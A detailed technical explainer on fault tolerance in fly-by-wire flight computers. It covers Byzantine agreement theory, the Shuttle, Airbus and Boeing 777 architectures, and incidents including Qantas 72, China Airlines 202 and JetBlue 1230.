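Both lanes of each command/monitor pair used the same flawed rules, so the pairs did not prevent the dive. They detected a difference afterwards because they had read the changing data at slightly different times. Computer 1 lost control of the elevators and computer 2 took over. Computer 2 followed the same rules, so it commanded the second pitch-down when more spikes met the same timing condition.

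Airbus had introduced the gap while correcting a different problem. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the original logic rejected unit 1, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the logic and added the 1.2-second hold. In its safety assessment, Airbus recognised that a false angle of attack could cause a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. But the only cause it identified was two units giving wrong data at once, which it calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

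Airbus knew that spikes occurred occasionally, but it had never encountered a unit that produced them repeatedly, and the unit manufacturer's failure analysis did not include that possibility. The ATSB found that the unit had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, but it could not establish what triggered this. The same unit had behaved similarly on a flight in 2006 without affecting the aircraft's path, so the fault in the selection logic had remained hidden.

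Flight 72 was the only known pitch-down of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The ATSB concluded that this rate was within the certification limit of one per ten million flight hours for an event of this severity. The rate was about 36 times Airbus's own target, but one event is too few to estimate the true rate with much precision.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for switching off a unit that behaved this way. That December, the crew of another Qantas flight used a version of it 28 seconds after a similar failure began. Airbus then redesigned the software. The new logic still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it no longer has the 1.2-second hold, and it rejects any unit whose angle-of-attack readings oscillate for the rest of the flight after the oscillation is detected. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*,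 the redesign prevents incorrect data from any one unit from affecting the result.

The ATSB thought Airbus could probably have found the gap by systematically testing every type of input in each mode of the logic, especially during changes between modes. It acknowledged that testing an entire flight control system this way would be difficult, but considered it easier to justify for a small design change or a safety-critical function.

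## Byzantine faults: when a faulty unit tells different channels different things

Exact voting works only if the healthy computers start from identical data, and a faulty unit can prevent this by sending different values to different computers. Suppose three computers vote on whether an aircraft has touched down, so that they can raise the spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift after landing. Computers A and B are healthy, but the wheels are only just brushing the runway, so B's sensor reads "no" and A's, a few milliseconds later, reads "yes". Computer C is faulty and sends "yes" to A and "no" to B.

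| | Value from A | Value from B | Value from C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer A | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Computer B | yes | no | no | no |

Computer A commands the spoilers up and computer B leaves them down, although both have applied the voting rule correctly. If another voter at the actuator compares the three computers' commands, the faulty computer's command decides the result.

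Taking the median limits the damage but does not remove it. If A reads 250 knots and B reads 252, C can send 240 to A and 260 to B. A's median is then 250 and B's is 252. The medians differ by no more than the healthy sensors do, but if the software changes mode at 251 knots, the two healthy computers are now in different modes.

A Byzantine fault makes a unit appear different to different observers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals of a Byzantine army trying to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors.

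### How a broken part sends two values at once

A worn or cracked component can cause a Byzantine fault without the malice in the story of the generals. Digital circuits represent 0 and 1 as voltages. In one common family of chips, a receiver must treat anything below 0.8 volts as 0 and anything above 2 volts as 1. Each receiver has its own switching point between these limits, which varies with manufacture, temperature and supply voltage. If a damaged transmitter produces 1.4 volts, a receiver that switches at 1.3 volts reads 1, and one that switches at 1.5 volts reads 0.

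Connecting every computer to the same wire therefore does not guarantee that they all receive the same value, as Lamport and colleagues point out. Check bits do not guarantee it either. The simplest check is a parity bit, which the transmitter sets so that the total number of 1s is even. If a data bit and its parity bit are both at 1.4 volts, one receiver can read them as 0 and 0 and another as 1 and 1, and both pairs pass the check. Longer checks make an undetected disagreement less likely but cannot rule it out.

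### Four units for one fault

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that three processors cannot tolerate one faulty one, as engineers had generally assumed they could. They asked when a group of processors can reach what they called interactive consistency. Each processor starts with a private value, such as a sensor reading, and they exchange messages in pairs. At the end, every healthy processor must hold the same list of values, one for each member of the group. The entry for a healthy processor must be its starting value, but the entry for a faulty one can be anything the healthy processors agree on.

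They proved that tolerating *m* faulty processors takes at least 3*m* + 1 processors in total, so more than two-thirds must be healthy. Their procedure uses *m* + 1 rounds of messages, and Lamport and colleagues credit Fischer and Lynch with proving that no procedure can guarantee agreement in fewer. The cost rises steeply with the number of faults:

| Faulty units to tolerate | Units needed | Rounds | Messages to share one unit's value |
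|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |

The last column counts each message in the basic 1982 algorithm separately. Designers can combine many of these messages, but the whole procedure runs once for every unit because each has to share its own value.

### Why three units cannot agree

Suppose a source unit, S, has to send a 1 or a 0 to units A and B. A and B then exchange the values they received. One of the three may be faulty, and nobody knows which.

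If S is healthy and sends 1 to both A and B, but B is faulty, B may report to A that it received 0. A then has a 1 from S and a report of 0 from B. A must use 1, because the rules require every unit to use a healthy source's value.

Now suppose S is the faulty unit and sends 1 to A and 0 to B. B truthfully reports the 0 to A. A has received the same messages as before, so it must again use 1. B has received a 0 from S and a report of 1 from A, so by the same reasoning with the roles reversed it must use 0, and the two healthy units use different values.

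Pease and colleagues proved that three units cannot guarantee agreement when one is faulty, however many rounds of messages they exchange, because the faulty unit can keep its messages consistent with both explanations. The proof extends to larger systems in which up to *m* units may be faulty. If there are no more than 3*m* units, they can be divided into three groups of at most *m*. One whole group may then be faulty, which puts the groups in the same position as S, A and B.

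Settling for approximate agreement does not help either. Lamport and colleagues showed that if three generals had a method for attacking within ten minutes of each other, they could use it to solve the exact problem, which is impossible for three generals. They advised readers to distrust informal arguments in this field, including their own sketch of the three-unit case, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The rigorous proof is in the 1980 paper.

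### Running the algorithm with four units

With a fourth unit, C, two rounds are enough. In the first, S sends its value to A, B and C. In the second, each of them relays the value it received to the other two. Each then takes the majority of its three values. This is the oral-messages algorithm from the 1982 paper, so named because a faulty unit can alter anything it relays, as a messenger can alter a spoken order.

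Suppose that S is healthy and sends an airspeed of 250 knots, but C is faulty and relays 300 to A and 200 to B:

| Unit | Received from S | Relayed by the others | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 250 from B, 300 from C | 250 |
| B | 250 | 250 from A, 200 from C | 250 |

Both healthy receivers use the correct value, because one faulty relay cannot outvote two correct copies.

If S is the faulty unit, it may send 250 to A, 260 to B and 270 to C:

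| Unit | Received from S | Relayed by the others | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 260 from B, 270 from C | none |
| B | 260 | 250 from A, 270 from C | none |
| C | 270 | 250 from A, 260 from B | none |

The three receivers are all healthy, so they relay what they received unchanged and all have the same three numbers. There is no majority, so each receiver uses a default value that the designers chose in advance. Lamport and colleagues also allow the median, which would be 260 for all three. Either way, the receivers agree without having to establish that S was faulty.

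Each unit then takes a turn as the source. At the end, all the healthy units hold the same list of four values, so any fixed rule for combining them gives the same result in every healthy unit. In the touchdown example, a two-against-two tie would be harmless because every healthy computer would break it the same way.

Seven units need a second round of relaying to tolerate two faults. If the source and one of the relaying units are both faulty, the relaying unit can pass different values to different receivers, as the source did. The units therefore have to apply the algorithm again to each relayed value, which accounts for most of the extra messages.

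### What signatures change

The three-unit argument depends on B being able to misreport what S sent. Signatures prevent this. A signature is extra data that only the sender can generate but every receiver can check, so a faulty relay can withhold a message but cannot change it undetected.

Suppose a faulty S sends a signed 250 to A and a signed 260 to B. A and B exchange the signed messages, so each then holds two different values signed by S. Only S could have signed both, so A and B both detect that S is faulty and use the same default value. Three units can therefore handle one fault. In general, signatures reduce the requirement from 3*m* + 1 units to 2*m* + 1 in a system that then votes, since the vote still needs a majority of healthy units. The number of rounds remains *m* + 1.

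Signatures do not need strong cryptography if they only have to guard against accidental faults. Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message by the sender's private odd number and keeping the remainder after division by a large power of two. With a 32-bit signature, a random malfunction would produce a valid signature about once in four billion attempts. This estimate assumes that the faulty unit cannot easily obtain another unit's private number. A faulty unit could also repeat an old message with its genuine signature, so each message needs a sequence number.

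### From SIFT to time-triggered buses

The theory of Byzantine faults came out of work on SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), a flight computer that SRI International, a Californian research institute, designed for NASA in the 1970s. SIFT used several general-purpose computers and did the voting in software. According to RVS, a German research group on system safety, the Byzantine papers arose from SRI's attempt to verify SIFT's operating system mathematically.

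SIFT used a large share of its processing time to exchange and vote on every value in software. In the 1980s, Bendix engineers developed MAFT (Multicomputer Architecture for Fault Tolerance), which gave each computer a separate processor for messages, voting and clock synchronisation, leaving the main processor free to run the control software.

Later designs moved much of this work into the data bus, the shared network that connects the computers. *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 2003) describes four such buses, including Honeywell's SAFEbus, which connects modules in the Boeing 777's information management system. SAFEbus gives each module two interface units, and each controls the other's access to the bus. The two units send copies of each message on separate lines so receivers can compare the copies. This makes it harder for one broken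 interface to send conflicting messages.

All four buses are mainly time-triggered, meaning units transmit on a fixed timetable. The oral-messages algorithm assumes that a receiver knows who sent each message and can tell when one is missing. A timetable meets both assumptions. If nothing arrives in a unit's slot, its message is missing. The slot also identifies the sender, so messages don't need to include a sender's address, which a faulty unit could get wrong.

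The timetable works only if the units' clocks agree, and a Byzantine fault can also prevent clock synchronisation. Suppose that B's clock is two milliseconds ahead of A's, and each computer sets its clock to the median of the three it reads. C's faulty clock appears two milliseconds behind A when A reads it, and two milliseconds ahead of B when B reads it. Each healthy computer finds that its own clock is the median, so it makes no correction. If their clocks drift in opposite directions by ten parts per million each, they will move another millisecond apart every 50 seconds. Lamport and colleagues write that keeping clocks synchronised when some are faulty is as difficult as the Byzantine generals problem.

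Gujarati, Bozhko and Brandenburg warn in *Real-Time Replica Consistency over Ethernet with Reliability Bounds* that replacing traditional buses with switched Ethernet exposes safety-critical systems to Byzantine errors caused by brief electrical disturbances.

### Are such faults too rare to matter?

Many engineers doubted that protection against Byzantine faults was worthwhile. RVS suggests that they were slow to take these faults seriously partly because the solutions needed so many processors and so much computing time. A unit that breaks usually stops sending or sends the same wrong value to every channel, and three channels can handle either failure.

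However, even rare Byzantine faults can be too frequent for a critical system. Rushby gives the usual requirement for the most critical aircraft functions as less than one failure in a billion hours. Suppose that an interface unit fails once in 100,000 hours and that only one in a thousand of those failures is Byzantine. If every Byzantine failure causes the system to fail, the system fails once in 100 million hours, ten times more often than the requirement allows.

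Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003) wrote in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* that designers still had many misconceptions about Byzantine faults, including about whether they really happen. According to RVS's summary, the paper describes a series of incidents in the digital controls of a major fly-by-wire airliner that almost led to the type being grounded.

Laboratory tests have also produced these faults. NASA's *Test Stories*, a collection of agreement failures that Driscoll edited in 2012, describes an experiment in which researchers fired heavy ions at an early controller chip for TTP/C, a time-triggered bus. The radiation flipped bits at random, and in several of many thousands of runs, the damaged chip began transmitting slightly too early. Chips with slightly fast clocks accepted its messages, while chips with slower clocks rejected them.

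The bus's clock synchronisation could have tolerated this fault. But TTP/C also had a membership service, which kept a common record of which units were working and stopped chips from communicating if they disagreed about a message. The healthy chips split into two groups, and when the fault persisted, the whole system sometimes failed. The radiation was artificial, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in a car or an aircraft. Later versions of the chip have extra protection against flipped bits.

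A better documented case from real equipment is the Space Shuttle. On 13 May 2008, *Discovery* was on the launch pad for mission STS-124, with four computers running as a redundant set. Technicians were loading propellant when computer 4 received data that differed from the others', and the set voted computer 4 out. Three seconds later, the same happened to computer 2. *STS-124* (Bergin, 2008) reports that when engineers switched off both computers and queried the unit that had supplied the data, computer 3 disagreed with computer 1, so no two of the four now agreed.

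All four computers were working correctly. NASA traces the fault to a cracked diode in a unit that collected data and sent it to the computers. The crack distorted the signal, making some pulses too short for the less sensitive receivers to detect. Computer 4 apparently had the least sensitive receiver, so it missed them first. As the crack widened, the pulses became shorter and the other computers began to miss them too.

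The redundancy management logic had removed healthy computers one after another because of a fault elsewhere. A fifth identical computer would only have been another receiver with its own sensitivity. According to NASA's account, four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, and the problem was that the logic did not handle Byzantine faults correctly. The same weakness had appeared earlier in a laboratory, when a technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data bus and the reflected signals split the four computers two against two.

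Engineers replaced the faulty unit, and *Discovery* launched on 31 May. The incident caused no harm, but the crack could have opened in flight. These cases show that Byzantine faults occur in practice. They do not provide a failure rate, and designers of less critical systems may still reasonably decide that the protection costs too much.

The label "Byzantine" can also be applied too widely. *A real-world Byzantine failure* (Daniels, 2021) uses it for the A330 computer shutdown at Taipei, after which the aircraft stopped 30 feet before the end of the runway. The command and monitor lanes had read different input values because of their timing. Lamport and colleagues treat this as a related problem, in which processors read a healthy input while it is changing. The remedy can be similar, but this problem can occur without any component failing.

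### Agreeing on a wrong value

A Byzantine agreement algorithm guarantees that healthy computers use the same value, but not that the value is correct. If an angle sensor sticks at two degrees while the aircraft is flying level, and sends that reading to every computer, they will all agree on the wrong angle. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend several separate sensors for any important input. The computers then need to agree on each sensor's reading before choosing between the readings, and the choice still depends on most of the sensors being right.

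The same gap exists in approximate versions of the problem, where computers only have to reach values close to each other. *Proximal Byzantine Agreement*, by Shadmon and Arden, notes that such methods strongly guarantee that the values will be close to each other but tend to offer weaker guarantees that the result will be close to the true value.

Agreement gives no protection against a software fault that all the computers share. Under the 3*m* + 1 rule, at most *m* units may be faulty at once, and a mistake in a common program can make all of them faulty. In the beta-factor model, exchanging messages leaves the shared term, β*p*, unchanged.

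The exchange can even make a shared software fault more dangerous. When computers work from slightly different sensor readings, a rare value that triggers the fault may reach only one of them, but once they agree on a single reading, any value that triggers the fault reaches all of them.

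## How fly-by-wire aircraft arrange their flight computers

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors turn the movement of the stick and pedals into electrical signals, computers calculate how far each control surface should move, and actuators move it. Most of the surfaces have no direct mechanical link to the pilots' controls, so the pilots could lose control of the aircraft if every computer stopped or all of them sent the same wrong command. Designers therefore have to decide how many computers to install and how different to make them from one another.

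### One in a billion, and never from a single failure

European and American certification rules require any catastrophic failure condition, roughly one that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Regulators' guidance interprets this as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The rules also require that no single failure can cause such a condition, however unlikely that failure is, so a manufacturer cannot meet this requirement by showing that a part breaks only once in ten billion hours.

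When regulators set the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Holding new designs to that record allowed one accident caused by system failures per ten million hours. The regulators guessed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one occurrence per billion hours.

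Identical computers alone can hardly meet this target. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours. If failures were independent, three computers would all fail in the same hour once in a trillion hours. But the lowest beta factor that the IEC 61508 scoring table gives for logic units is 0.5 per cent. At that value, a shared cause would disable all three computers once in two million hours, 500 times as often as the target allows. To meet the target, β would have to be no more than 0.001 per cent.

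If a second group of computers, built differently, also fails once in two million hours, both groups will fail in the same hour about once in four trillion hours. This figure is valid only if the two groups fail independently.

These calculations cover equipment failures but not software errors. Regulators accept that nobody can credibly estimate the probability of a software error, and no manufacturer could fly enough test hours to measure how often errors this rare occur. Regulators instead require the most demanding development and checking process for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Each manufacturer must still judge how far to trust a single carefully checked program, and the three designs below reflect different judgements.

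### The Space Shuttle: four alike and one different

The Space Shuttle carried five identical IBM computers. During launch and landing, four ran the same primary software, which IBM wrote, and the fifth ran a smaller backup program by Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Sklaroff, an IBM engineer, described how the four worked together in *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (1976).

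The four primary computers received the same sensor data, synchronized by exchanging signals at fixed points in their programs, and compared their results. They used mechanical voting for the control surfaces. Each computer sent its command to a separate hydraulic input on the actuator, and the actuator could disconnect an input that was resisting the other three.

With four computers, the Shuttle could continue after one failure and still return safely after a second. The working computers could outvote the first faulty one three to one and the next two to one. Warning lights showed which computers disagreed with each other, but the crew decided whether to switch one off.

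The fifth computer protected against a mistake in the primary program, which the vote could not detect. It followed the flight by reading the sensor data that the primary computers requested, and it took control only if an astronaut pressed a button. No crew ever had to use it. It had the same hardware as the other four, so it did not protect against a design flaw in the computers themselves.

The link between the two programs delayed the Shuttle's first launch, planned for 10 April 1981. Garman, a NASA software manager, explained why in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981). When technicians switched on the first primary computer, there was about a one-in-67 chance that part of its work would start one cycle out of step with the rest. The other three took their timing from the first, so all four agreed. The backup program detected that some data were arriving at the wrong time and, as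 designed, stopped reading the data. The orbiter could not launch without a working backup. NASA restarted the primary computers and launched two days later.

The primary program started tasks according to their priority, while the backup worked to a fixed timetable. Connecting two such different systems made this problem possible, and neither would have had it alone.

### Airbus: pairs that hand over control

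Brière and Traverse, who worked on the flight controls, describe the Airbus approach in *AIRBUS A320/A330/A340 Electrical Flight Controls* (1993). Each computer has a command lane and a monitor lane, and it shuts itself down if the two disagree. One computer commands a given surface at a time, and if it shuts down, another on standby takes over.

The A320, which entered service in 1988, has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler elevator computers (SECs) for pitch and roll. The two types use different processors. Separate teams wrote the command and monitor programs for each type, so there are four programs in all. ELAC 2 normally commands the elevators. If it fails, ELAC 1 takes over, and if both fail, an SEC does. If every computer stops, the pilots can still mechanically adjust the horizontal stabiliser and move the rudder, which gives them time to restore some of the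 system.

On the larger A330, three primary and two secondary computers have similar roles. The first primary computer is normally the master, which calculates the orders for the whole aircraft. If it fails, the second becomes master, and if that fails too, the third does. The secondary computers can move the control surfaces if all three primaries are lost, but they apply simpler rules and leave out some protections against extreme manoeuvres.

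Because no voter compares the separate computers' final orders, the system depends on each pair to detect its own errors. If a pair fails to detect a wrong order, it can send that order to the control surface even when every other computer has calculated the right one. An unnecessary shutdown also does harm, because it leaves one fewer backup.

### The Boeing 777: nine lanes and one program

*Triple-Triple Redundant 777 Primary Flight Computer* (1996), by the Boeing engineer Yeh, describes the 777's three primary flight computers, each of which has three lanes. Within each computer, one lane uses an Intel processor, one a Motorola and one an AMD. One lane commands at a time while the other two check it. If the commanding lane fails, another takes over and the computer stays in service.

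The computers also check one another. Each sends its proposed command over its own data bus, receives the other two computers' proposed commands, and selects the median. A wrong command from one computer therefore does not reach the control surfaces unless a second computer produces a similar error. Separate electronic units receive the selected command and drive the actuators.

Using different processors protects against mistakes in chip design, such as the one users discovered in 1994 that made Intel's Pentium processor give wrong answers to some divisions. A mistake like that in one of the 777's chips would affect one lane in each of the three computers, and the other two lanes could detect it.

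Boeing originally planned to use separately written programs as well, and its supplier, GEC-Marconi Avionics, began with three programming teams. By Yeh's account, the teams had to ask Boeing so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Boeing's answers gave all three the same interpretation of any unclear passage, including any mistake in that interpretation. Boeing chose instead to concentrate on checking one program thoroughly. Three different compilers translate that program into instructions for the three types of processor.

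A mistake in the source code can therefore appear in all nine lanes. The main protection is a direct mode, in which the actuator electronics bypass the primary computers and move the surfaces in proportion to the pilots' controls. The pilots lose the computers' assistance but do not depend on a second complex program. Cables to the stabiliser and a pair of spoilers provide a further backup.

| | Space Shuttle | Airbus A330 | Boeing 777 |
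|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Four primary, one backup | Three primary, two secondary | Three primary |
| Lanes in each computer | One | Two | Three |
| Processors | The same in all five | Different in primary and secondary computers | Different in each lane |
| Programs | One for the primaries, one for the backup | Separate programs for each lane and type | One, with three compilers |
| Defence against one wrong order | Other computers overpower it at the actuator | The lanes disagree and the computer shuts down | Lanes check each other, and computers take the median |
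| If all the primaries fail | Crew switch to the backup | Secondary computers take over | Actuator electronics follow the pilots' controls directly |

Airbus uses the most software diversity of the three, but its different programs still follow shared requirements, including those for when a computer should shut down. A landing in Taipei showed the effect of faulty shutdown rules.

### China Airlines Flight 202

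On 14 June 2020, an A330 flying from Shanghai landed in rain at Taipei's Songshan Airport, according to Aviation Safety Network. Within seconds of touchdown, all three primary flight control computers shut down. Taiwanese investigators traced the shutdowns to the comparison between the command and monitor lanes, according to findings reproduced in AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* (2021).

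The lanes do not share a clock, and in all three computers they happened to be unusually far out of step. The pilot was also moving the rudder pedals. If the pedal movement was changing the rudder order by 30 degrees per second and one lane read the pedals 40 milliseconds after the other, the two orders would differ by 1.2 degrees even though both lanes were working correctly.

Touchdown made the difference more serious. An A330 turns pedal movements into rudder orders using one set of rules, or control law, in the air and another on the ground. Lanes that are out of step can change laws at slightly different times. The main landing gear signals also switched repeatedly between "air" and "ground" for at least half a second as the wheels met the runway. During the change of law, the difference between the two rudder orders exceeded the monitoring threshold, and primary computer 1 shut down.

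Computer 2 became the master, but its lanes were also well out of sync, and it shut down for the same reason. Computer 3 then took over and also shut down. Both replacements had taken over during the same landing, with the same pedal movements and comparison rules.

Of the three devices that help the pilots slow the aircraft, the ground spoilers needed one working primary computer, the automatic brakes needed two, and the thrust reversers needed a signal from either computer 1 or computer 3.

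| Primary computers lost | Ground spoilers | Automatic brakes | Thrust reversers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Available | Available | Available |
| 1 and 2 | Available | Lost | Available |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The flight recorder registered the failure of the automatic brakes about three seconds after touchdown and the failure of all three computers a second later. The spoilers, which had begun to rise, folded down again. The pilot flying asked twice whether the automatic brakes were on, and the other pilot said they were not. Ten seconds after touchdown, the pilot flying pressed the brake pedals fully. By then the aircraft had covered more than 2,000 feet of wet runway. A few seconds later he asked the other pilot to help him brake, and both pressed the pedals until the aircraft stopped, 30 feet from the end of the runway.

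At touchdown speed, the aircraft covered 30 feet in about an eighth of a second. The investigators calculated that it should have had 172 feet to spare even without the three computers, and suggested that the tailwind, the runway surface and the pilots' braking might explain the difference. They warned that a longer flare or a more slippery runway could have caused an overrun even if the pilots had braked fully as soon as they knew the automatic brakes had failed. Nobody on board was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged.

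The pilots could still move all the main control surfaces, because the A330 had reverted to simpler control rules that did not need the primary computers. This backup did not extend to the spoilers, reversers or automatic brakes, which all help the aircraft stop and all depended on one type of computer.

Airbus found no other case of all three primary computers failing at touchdown on A330s and A340s. Those with electrically controlled rudders had flown 44.3 million hours and 8.7 million flights by April 2020. If such events occur randomly at a constant rate, one event in 44.3 million hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 8 million hours to one in 1.75 billion. The record therefore cannot show whether the system met the one-in-a-billion target that would apply if regulators classed the event as catastrophic. Flights are also a better measure of exposure here than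 hours, because the fault could occur only at touchdown.

An analysis that considered only the lanes' timing might have made the event look less likely than it was. If each computer's lanes are far enough out of step for a badly timed pedal movement to shut it down on one landing in 100, independently of the other computers, then all three will be vulnerable on one landing in a million, or about nine times in 8.7 million flights. On those landings, one badly timed pedal movement is enough to shut down all three computers. Treating the shutdowns as independent would mean counting three such movements when only one has to occur.

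### A Byzantine fault or a shared monitor?

Daniels, who called the Taipei incident a Byzantine failure, pointed to Driscoll's papers on how Boeing designed the 777 to avoid such failures. The comparison has some merit, because the rudder orders would have been much closer if the two lanes had exchanged their inputs and agreed on a common set before calculating, as Byzantine agreement methods require.

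A Byzantine fault normally starts with a faulty unit, but the investigators did not find one. Tests on computer 1 after the flight found nothing wrong with it. Its fault record showed that the comparison between the lanes, not a hardware failure, had triggered the shutdown.

The Byzantine explanation also accounts only for the disagreement inside each computer. Explaining the loss of all three requires looking at what they shared. They had the same threshold for rudder orders, and none could distinguish a timing difference from a dangerous error. Each responded by shutting down, even though the aircraft was already on the runway and needed at least one of them for the spoilers. A fourth primary computer of the same type might have lasted longer if its lanes had been better synchronised, but it would have had the same weakness.

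Synchronising the lanes, or making them agree on inputs, would prevent most of the false differences. A threshold that allowed for the change of control law would prevent a remaining difference from shutting down a healthy computer, and would help to stop successive computers from shutting down for the same reason within a few seconds. The incident is therefore best described as a common-cause failure of the monitors, triggered by a timing problem that resembles a Byzantine fault.

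### JetBlue Flight 1230

The Airbus arrangement can fail either by shutting down healthy computers or by letting a computer send a wrong order before its monitor stops it. Investigators are considering whether the second failure occurred on an A320.

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots and it lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers received minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the NTSB's text, as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site.

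The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent. According to an early notice from France's accident investigation bureau, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switch from one ELAC to another. JetBlue's technical staff examined the flight data and identified ELAC 2 as the cause, according to the service report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026). Mechanics replaced the computer. ELAC 2 normally commands an A320's elevators, so the airline's diagnosis is consistent with the design, but it does not establish what went wrong inside the computer.

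On 28 November, Airbus warned operators about the ELAC B computer running software version L104. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA issued emergency directives that day. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight so that each aircraft used version L103+. An aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

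Airbus said around 6,000 aircraft might be affected. Industry sources cited in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) said about two-thirds of them needed a brief return to the earlier software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 had configurations that might need the change. The agency estimated three hours of labour for each. Airbus (2025) reported in a December update that fewer than 100 of the 6,000 aircraft were still waiting.

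The quick response makes sense because regulators thought an unwanted elevator movement could, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure, even though Flight 1230 had lost only 100 feet. The FAA added that this could prevent continued safe flight and landing. If a malfunction in one computer could do that, the design would break the rule against catastrophic single failures, however unlikely the malfunction was estimated to be.

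### Solar radiation and the state of the investigation

Airbus (2025) said in its 28 November statement that, according to its analysis of the event, strong solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Its notice to operators described the ELAC B with L104 as vulnerable to solar flares.

The proposed mechanism is physically possible. A high-energy particle can pass through a memory chip and leave enough electric charge to change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. The chip may suffer no lasting damage and pass every later test. Designers can add check bits that detect or correct such changes. Software can also compare stored values or refresh them regularly, so one software version may be more vulnerable than another on the same hardware.

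The NTSB has not established that this happened on Flight 1230. It released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside, and the text reproduced by NTSB Reports does not mention radiation. According to that text, Airbus's preliminary assessment identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, and the investigation was ongoing. Investigators had watched the examination of the ELACs at a Thales site in France and sent other components to their manufacturers for testing.

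EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July 2026. Like the emergency directive, it describes a malfunction of the affected ELAC as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected configurations and allows airlines to install later approved versions as well as L103+.

Airbus's explanation and the NTSB's wording are compatible, since a particle could have changed the data and a weakness in the software could have let the change affect the elevators. But a software fault could also produce a wrong command without radiation, and a problem during the switch between computers could prolong the effect. Restoring the earlier software is a sensible precaution in each case, so doing it is not evidence that radiation was the trigger.

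Thales, which makes the ELAC, maintained that the computer met Airbus's specification and that the software in question was not its responsibility, according to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, a Greek news report. The NTSB has not ruled on this claim.

If a particle changes one value in one lane, the monitor should detect that the two lanes disagree and shut down the computer before the elevator moves far. To go undetected, an error would have to reach both lanes, enter the command after the lanes were compared, or last too briefly to trigger the monitor. In its published account, the NTSB also does not explain which of these, if any, occurred, or why the nose stayed down for several seconds.

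## Redundant sensors disabled by the same ice or water

Even flight control computers that work perfectly depend on sensors outside the aircraft, which are all exposed to the same weather. In 2009, ice blocked the three airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The computers detected the problem because the probes gave different wrong speeds. On each of two smaller Airbuses, two angle-of-attack sensors froze at similar angles, so the computers accepted their wrong readings by majority vote.

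### How the sensors work

A pitot probe is a small tube that faces forwards. Air entering it comes to a stop, and the pressure inside, the total pressure, rises with speed. Other sensors measure the static pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding air. A computer calculates the speed from the ratio of the two. If *M* is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, then

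total pressure ÷ static pressure = (1 + 0.2*M*²)^3.5.

The total pressure is 52 per cent higher than the static pressure at Mach 0.8, a normal cruising speed, but only 6 per cent higher at Mach 0.3. When ice obstructs the tube, the pressure inside falls towards the static pressure, so the calculated speed drops.

Other measurements go wrong too, because the computer uses the Mach number to correct them. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the example of an A330 whose measured Mach number falls from 0.8 to 0.3 because of icing:

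| | True value | Value with a blocked probe |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed shown to the pilots | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The false tailwind appears because the computer compares the wrong airspeed with a ground speed that is still correct.

An angle-of-attack vane is a small fin on a pivot at the side of the fuselage. It turns to line up with the airflow, and a sensor measures its rotation. If water freezes around the pivot, the vane stays at its last angle. That reading can look reasonable for a long time, because the angle of attack hardly changes in steady cruise.

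### One cloud, three probes

Each of the A330's three pitot probes has its own heating controller and supplies a separate air data unit. The cockpit standby instrument shares the third probe, so it does not add a fourth channel.

This separation protects against a broken heater or computer, but not against icing that affects all the probes. At Mach 0.8 the aircraft covers about 237 metres per second, so probes a few metres apart enter a cloud within hundredths of a second of each other. If the cloud contains more ice than one heater can melt, it will probably overwhelm identical heaters nearby.

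Ice crystals at high altitude bounce off the outside of a probe and leave no visible ice there. Some enter the tube and can block it if they build up faster than the heater melts them and the drain holes remove the water. According to BEA, the blockage usually clears within one or two minutes, once the aircraft reaches air with fewer crystals.

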